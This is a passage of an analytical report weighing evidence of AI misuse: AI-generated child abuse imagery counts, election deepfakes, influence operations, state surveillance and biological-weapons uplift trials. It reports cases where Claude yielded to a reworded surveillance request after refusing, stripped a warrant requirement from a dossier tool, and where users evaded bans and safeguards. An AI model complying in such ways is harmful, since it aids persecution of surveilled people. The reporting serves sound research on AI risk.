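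That modest rise combines a large increase in videos with what seems to be a large fall in still images. Videos rose from 13 to 3,440, which the charity reported as an increase of 26,362 per cent. The percentage is so high mainly because the starting number was tiny. Subtracting the videos from the totals leaves about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, so the number of stills seems to have fallen by a third.

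The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse images then rose again. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. These figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
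|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 to 4,600 | 3,440 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included in the half-year figure |

The "40 per cent" in the headline compares a six-month total with the total for all of 2025. At the same pace for a full year, the total would be 2.8 times that of 2025, but only about 1.8 times that of 2024. People could have cited the fall in stills a year ago to play the problem down, and can now use that low point as a baseline to play it up. The count also depends on where analysts look and for how long.

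AI still accounts for a small part of the material the Internet Watch Foundation sees. Its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* records 63,682 videos that analysts confirmed as criminal, and the number of AI-generated videos is about 5 per cent of that figure. A sceptic could reasonably say that a policy aimed only at AI would not address most of the problem.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that AI videos often include real, recognisable victims, and that 65 per cent of the videos fell into the most severe category in British law. The fact that a computer made the material therefore doesn't make it harmless. Counts of the material don't show how many children it affects, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child, according to the Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

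### Children who report their own images

Some of the strongest evidence comes from Report Remove, though its numbers are much smaller. The charity runs this service with the helpline Childline to let under-18s in Britain ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken off the internet. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which children believed that somebody had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Those 397 were about one in five of the 1,894 reports the service received that year.

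CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) points out that some of these images may have been made with older editing tools. The children may also sometimes be wrong. But by the end of June the charity had confirmed child sexual abuse material in 268 reports of suspected fakes, according to ESCB (2026), a British children's safeguarding site.

Victims of fake sexual images are unusually good witnesses to the misuse. A girl who sees her own face on a naked body knows that she never posed for the picture, whereas a fraud victim usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the email. But many victims of these images will be too ashamed to come forward.

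### Election deepfakes in 2024

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation measurably changed a result in the many national elections of 2024. Commentators had expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) to disrupt those elections.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) examined 78 cases from that year. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive; campaigns had, for example, used AI to translate a speech or improve a video. Where somebody did want to deceive, Kapoor and Narayanan thought that cheap conventional methods, such as a misleading caption on a real photograph, would have worked about as well. They didn't dispute that the deepfakes existed, but questioned how much risk AI had added.

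A finding of "no measurable change" doesn't rule out a small effect, because small effects are nearly impossible to measure in an election. If 200,000 people see a fake video and one in 1,000 of them switches candidate, 200 votes move and the margin changes by 400. No opinion poll could detect that. In almost every contest it wouldn't matter, but a few are decided by fewer than 400 votes.

### The 2026 midterms

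American campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. By one count, they and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). About 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it, according to *Fortune*.

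The $187 million is what it cost to show the ads, and most of it would probably have been spent on other ads if AI didn't exist. An ad without an AI label isn't necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, which hardly anyone would mind. Others fabricated statements by opponents, such as a monologue attributed to a Texas Senate candidate. A total that includes both kinds of ad measures how popular AI has become with campaigns.

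Ads in the Texas Senate race had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June, PolitiFact reports. An impression is one appearance on one screen, so the ads would have reached 200,000 people if each person saw them seven times. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. A bill that would have required campaigns to disclose AI in their ads passed the Texas House but stalled in the state Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

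The ads may even have hurt the people who paid for them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that such ads can backfire because many Americans distrust AI. Andrew Cuomo drew wide criticism for AI-made ads attacking Zohran Mamdani in the New York mayoral race, which Mamdani won, though Cuomo's defeat had many causes. In California, by contrast, AI-generated videos helped make candidate Spencer Pratt famous, and fans made many of them without the campaign's help.

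Conversation seems to persuade better than advertising. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with a chatbot. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical video ads in earlier elections. But the participants had agreed to talk for a study, while a campaign has to find willing listeners first. A shift of a few points in attitude also need not change anyone's vote.

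### Nine influence operations and their audiences

Anthropic's September report adds evidence that influence operations struggle to find an audience. It describes nine such operations, which it defines as attempts to manipulate public discussion, usually while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (the material stayed within a single community on one platform) to six (the widest reach).

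| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Some of the work Claude did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A pro-government operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts that posed as ordinary citizens' opinions | 1 |
| A French advertising agency | Many of the 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company, aiming at Malaysia | Software to manage about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Live conversations in the name of a real activist | 2 |
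| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, and posts in six languages | 3 |
| A supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | At least 300 invented news stories | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for other people to deliver at the United Nations | 3 |
| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts for a local radio station | 4 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and scripts | not rated |

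Most of the material drew little or no genuine attention. The operations that reached the most people already had a radio station or a broadcaster. AI made text almost free to produce, but it did not bring readers to fake newspapers. A company trying to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to volunteer these findings.

This is less reassuring given that Anthropic often closes accounts while an operation is still being built, so some of these campaigns failed because the company stopped them. Anthropic also can't track the material after it leaves Claude. The Malaysian platform's own dashboard showed millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify the numbers, and the operators could buy or fake views. They once asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister.

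Reach is also a poor measure of the operation that impersonated an activist. The people behind it had Claude study about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and then talk politics with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were being deceived. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, some with a history of arrests. An operation like this could seriously harm a few dozen people without the public noticing. If persuasion by conversation works outside the laboratory, it would probably look like this, or like the dating apps, where 25,000 people talked to a machine at length.

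### Surveillance needs no audience

The same report describes governments and their contractors using Claude to watch people. Surveillance can succeed without convincing anyone of anything. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks for the state intelligence service. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't shut down the system, which runs on local computers with a local AI model.

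Other cases involved smaller groups of targets:

- In China, a user whom Anthropic linked to a police academy had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting them before they delivered a petition or summoning them for questioning. Claude refused at first and then gave in to a reworded request.
- A contractor, probably working for Chinese state security, had Claude write to people in Syria in the local dialect of Arabic, in order to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters. The contractor didn't speak Arabic.
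- An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The unit's organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

These governments persecuted much the same people before they had chatbots, as Anthropic says, so the cases don't show that AI created the repression. They do give some idea of how much labor AI saves. One Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, it is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. If that is right, staff numbers no longer limit how many people such a unit can watch.

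Anthropic does not link any of these cases to a particular arrest, and the targets seldom learn that anyone has a file on them. This misuse will therefore produce few complaints or victims' statements.

### The distance from output to harm

These harms differ in how much must happen after AI generates the content. A sexual image of a real person can hurt that person as soon as somebody shares it. A fraudster's message must fool someone into sending money, and a bank may still stop the payment. Propaganda must reach an audience and change minds enough to affect a vote. Each additional step is another point at which the attempt can fail, and makes it harder for investigators to tell what AI contributed.

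The claim that no harm occurs is therefore false, and the sexual images are the clearest evidence against it. The Grok images were public, two separate counts put the number of sexualised ones in the millions, and children are reporting fakes of themselves to a charity that has confirmed hundreds of cases. AI also contributed heavily to this harm, because it made the images.

The evidence on election manipulation gives the strongest support to the view that people overstate AI's effects. Campaigns and governments clearly use AI, but there is very little evidence that it has changed many votes. This conclusion doesn't apply to state surveillance, where the evidence of use is alarming and hardly anyone can measure the effects.

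The evidence on fraud falls between that on sexual images and that on political manipulation. The losses are beyond dispute, and AI clearly mattered in a case like Arup's. But politicians who cite $893 million as the damage done by AI, or dismiss it as 4 per cent of the total, are relying on what victims happened to mention in their complaints.

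## Evidence on biological weapons

No one has publicly reported a biological attack carried out with AI's help. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that past examples of biological misuse have mostly come from research settings. Some of the people most worried accept this. Guerra (2026) calls in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for several layers of defence before such weapons become "demonstrably effective".

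Sceptics can therefore fairly say that this harm has not occurred. But biological attacks were very rare before chatbots existed, so a few more years without one would show little about whether AI has made them easier. Most of the evidence comes instead from uplift studies.

### How an uplift study works

In a typical uplift study, volunteers with an AI model and volunteers with only the internet attempt the same task. Several choices can make the uplift look smaller or larger than it would be for a real attacker:

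- Most studies recruit novices, who may not notice a model's mistakes. Such a study can miss help that a trained biologist would get. Volunteers may also give up sooner than a fanatic would.
- A comparison with people who have no help at all exaggerates what AI adds, while a comparison with people who have another chatbot hides what both chatbots add. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so researchers have to block these to keep AI away from the internet-only group.
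- Suppose AI finds in one hour what takes ten hours to find with a search engine. In a five-hour test only the AI group succeeds, and AI looks decisive. In an eight-week test both groups succeed, and AI looks useless.
- A written plan can earn 90 points out of 100 and still fail because of one missing step. Researchers can avoid this by counting only complete successes, but then they ignore partial progress and need many more participants if few people succeed.

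The model's safeguards matter too. If it refuses to answer, the study measures the refusals as well as the model's knowledge.

### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

In early 2024 the RAND Corporation published a study in which 36 people planned hypothetical biological attacks, some with AI and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. Those written with one model scored slightly below the internet-only plans, and those written with another scored slightly above. The participants used models with their normal safeguards, and refusals hindered them, so the study may have understated how much information the models could provide without those safeguards.

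OpenAI published a larger trial that January, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It gave participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain either one. The experts' larger gain still suggested that people who already know some biology may get more from a model than beginners.

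Anthropic then ran several controlled trials in which people planned how to acquire a hypothetical biological weapon. In March 2025, it reported that AI helped novices somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Two months later, it reported that people using Claude Opus 4 had scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model stricter safeguards.

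They also complain that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, some with only eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one person can change the result. If nine people using AI score 20 and the tenth scores 100, the average is 28, which looks like a 40 per cent uplift over a group in which everyone scores 20. But AI may have helped only the tenth person, or that person may have been unusually good at the task. Anthropic's trial was a reasonable basis for caution, but it couldn't estimate the danger precisely.

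Two RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. This conclusion is much more alarming than that of RAND's 2024 study. They base it on examples, which can show that a model gives relevant guidance but not how many people would succeed by following it, or how many would have succeeded without it.

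### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston for a test in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

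The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

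| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI produced no detectable gain on the trial's main measure. The result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, and it is the strongest experimental evidence for the view that people overstate the danger from novices with chatbots.

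Only nine people in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core tasks, so the result doesn't rule out that AI helps. It is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's higher success rate on that task was statistically significant. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.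 They chose this combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had announced in advance.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants also did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine them into one project. The success rates therefore don't measure the chance that a beginner could make a weapon.

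The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Companies that only wanted to spread alarm would have had little reason to help pay for such a test. But the Forum's founders also stood to gain from a reassuring result, since it would make their models easier to sell.

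### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the result as proof that "tacit knowledge", the skill that scientists learn by doing and can't easily write down, protects the public from novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked at one of the core tasks, in which people had to choose the right materials before doing any work by hand. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested a success rate of 21 per cent for the manual work. Many of the 56, however, had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could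 have worked, and the 12 successes were 41 per cent of that group.

The models had often given wrong advice, which explains at least part of the poor result. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. But the 41 per cent figure may be too high for beginners in general, because the 29 who avoided the early mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. The reanalysis can't show how the others would have done with better advice.

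Rodriguez and colleagues come from RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological threats. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to finish the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Inexperience was clearly a large obstacle in 2025, but part of that obstacle was a lack of good advice, which better models can provide.

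### Large gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found far more uplift when they tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Their 57 participants included ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, who alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one long programming task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

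Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. That suggests the novices weren't getting the models' best answers, and that uplift could grow as people learn to use AI, even if the models stay the same. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

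A few participants in the study found questions from two of the problem sets online, and everyone knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. But even the bottom of the range, 2.63, is a large effect, and these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies used models from the same period but reached very different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

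One reason is that a computer task ends with an answer, which a chatbot can produce, while in a laboratory someone still has to use the answer correctly and notice when something has gone wrong. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that an AI system made for drug discovery can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours if people use it in reverse. Those molecules are only designs until somebody makes them. The same article says that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient.

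Another likely reason is that people with eight weeks and a search engine can find much of what a chatbot would have told them on the first day.

Even so, a large gain in planning could matter a great deal. Suppose a project needs both a sound plan and sound laboratory work, and a beginner has a 5 per cent chance of doing the laboratory work soundly, with or without AI. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 20 to 80 per cent, the chance of success rises from 1 to 4 per cent. A sceptic could correctly say that 96 per cent of such people would still fail, and a worried observer that AI has quadrupled the danger. Most of the gain would disappear if beginners could work out a sound plan without AI, given enough time.

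### Trials of newer models

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that companies launched four leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Its results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then they applied to an older generation of AI.

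Righetti wants a new trial about every six months, with several models tested together, to check whether cheaper tests are still accurate. He thinks it may be tolerable to release a model before such a trial ends if its developer can tighten the safeguards later, which doesn't work for open-weight models.

Anthropic has reported a newer trial in which biologists with doctorates who used Claude Mythos Preview earned 64 per cent of the available marks for their plans, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet. None of the plans was judged fully workable. The trial had only 33 participants, but it suggests that experts now get real help with planning, which OpenAI's 2024 trial could not establish.

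The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its new model, Beam, would help novices more than an existing model, Kimi K3. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus and could use only the model assigned to them. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices "material" uplift, citing the small sample and one participant's extreme score.

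The trial doesn't show that there was no uplift. Its small sample and extreme score are reasons to say that it couldn't measure uplift. A comparison between two models can at best estimate the marginal risk over a model that people can already use, and it can't show how either model compares with the internet. Reflection acknowledged that the trial did not test laboratory skill and said that it was in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

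### The five cases in Anthropic's September report

Trials show what volunteers can do, but not whether anyone with dangerous intentions is trying to do the same. Anthropic presented its five biological cases as evidence on that question, and wrote that to its knowledge no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists who had all evaded the company's ban on users in certain countries, and Anthropic banned their accounts.

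| What the user was working on | What worried Anthropic | What its safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research on the chikungunya virus | The work was to take place at a military research institute | Blocked the requests |
| Several weeks of planning for research on bird flu | The research could produce a more dangerous virus, and the user concealed their identity | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
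| A grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A state-linked laboratory would do the work, and the user had bought access through a covert reseller | Did not block it, and Claude Opus 5 helped to draft the whole application in about an hour |
| A database of venom components, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | The work was part of a state-supported programme and could also produce harmful compounds | Let most of it through |
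| The redesign of several toxins, mostly described as medical research | The user told Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports | Let most of it through |

The first two cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such research can help scientists prepare for a natural outbreak, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

Headlines that Anthropic had "blocked" these efforts were only partly right. In the last three cases, the filters let most or all of the work through. Anthropic says this was deliberate for the venom and toxin research, because it designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds. Even in the chikungunya case, the people who ran the platform behind the request regained access within days of the ban. They sent other companies' models the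 requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude later helped edit some of the research documents.

Anthropic also doesn't claim to have found a weapons programme. It writes that it does "not assert that" the researchers "intended harm", and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further, reporting that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

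The amount of uplift is mostly unknown. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help in the bird flu case, because the user had access only to weak models. AI clearly saved time on the grant application that took an hour, but writing an application faster is very different from making a weapon.

Anthropic argues that skilled weapons researchers would hide their purpose behind plausible civilian work. It gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme in which most scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The example is good, but the argument makes suspicion very hard to refute, because scientists can't clear their names by showing that their work looks innocent.

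### What biosecurity experts concluded

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries because exposing people who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them. That is a good reason, but it means readers have to rely on the company's word more than in the Russian hacking case, where Microsoft had described some of the same activity.

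Two former officials who read the report before its release found it convincing. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that it described "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said it gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were secretly using AI. Neither is reported to have had evidence beyond Anthropic's. Weber's description is stronger than that of Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

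Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, collected more sceptical reactions. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The viruses already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The American military also sponsors research on infectious diseases. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

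Koblentz thinks the evasion could indicate secrecy, but could also come from scientists who want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around a block to use tools that American and European colleagues already have. Anyone in a blocked country has to evade the controls to use Claude, whether they work on vaccines or weapons, so the evasion is weak evidence of weapons work.

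In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It said that some had notable potential for harm but did not say how many.

Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote in a post quoted by Gounder that Anthropic deserved credit for detecting and disclosing these attempts. He was more worried that the company had done so voluntarily, since no American policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security. His concern doesn't depend on whether these scientists were innocent. If a company can't tell vaccine research from weapons research by reading the requests, it needs to know who is asking. Anthropic and Weber both want to restrict the most powerful biological tools to trusted researchers.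 That would deal with the problem better than stricter filters, but it would exclude some honest scientists because of the country they work in.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for a 2025 report. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

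On these figures, AI would make such an epidemic five times as likely, and precautions could remove almost all of the increase. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 seems to have reached it by April 2025, when it outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

The laboratory trial gives a reason to doubt the other half of the forecast, that a model with such a test score would add so much danger. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that AI would raise the success rate on the core tasks by 15 percentage points, from 12 to 27 per cent, but the AI group did slightly worse than the internet-only group. The forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, even though models improved on tests faster than they expected.

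According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk converged notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They apparently think that other obstacles, such as difficulty obtaining materials or a lack of desire to cause an outbreak, would prevent much of the uplift from increasing the risk.

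GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes how to turn test results into risk estimates for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. Its numbers are meant partly to show which assumptions experts disagree about. It warns that other dangers, including state weapons programmes, need separate analysis.

The scientists in Anthropic's cases had training and funding, and some appeared to have access to suitable laboratories. A trial in which undergraduates struggle to grow cells shows very little about how much AI could help such people. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. These trials would also need stricter oversight because they could produce dangerous knowledge.
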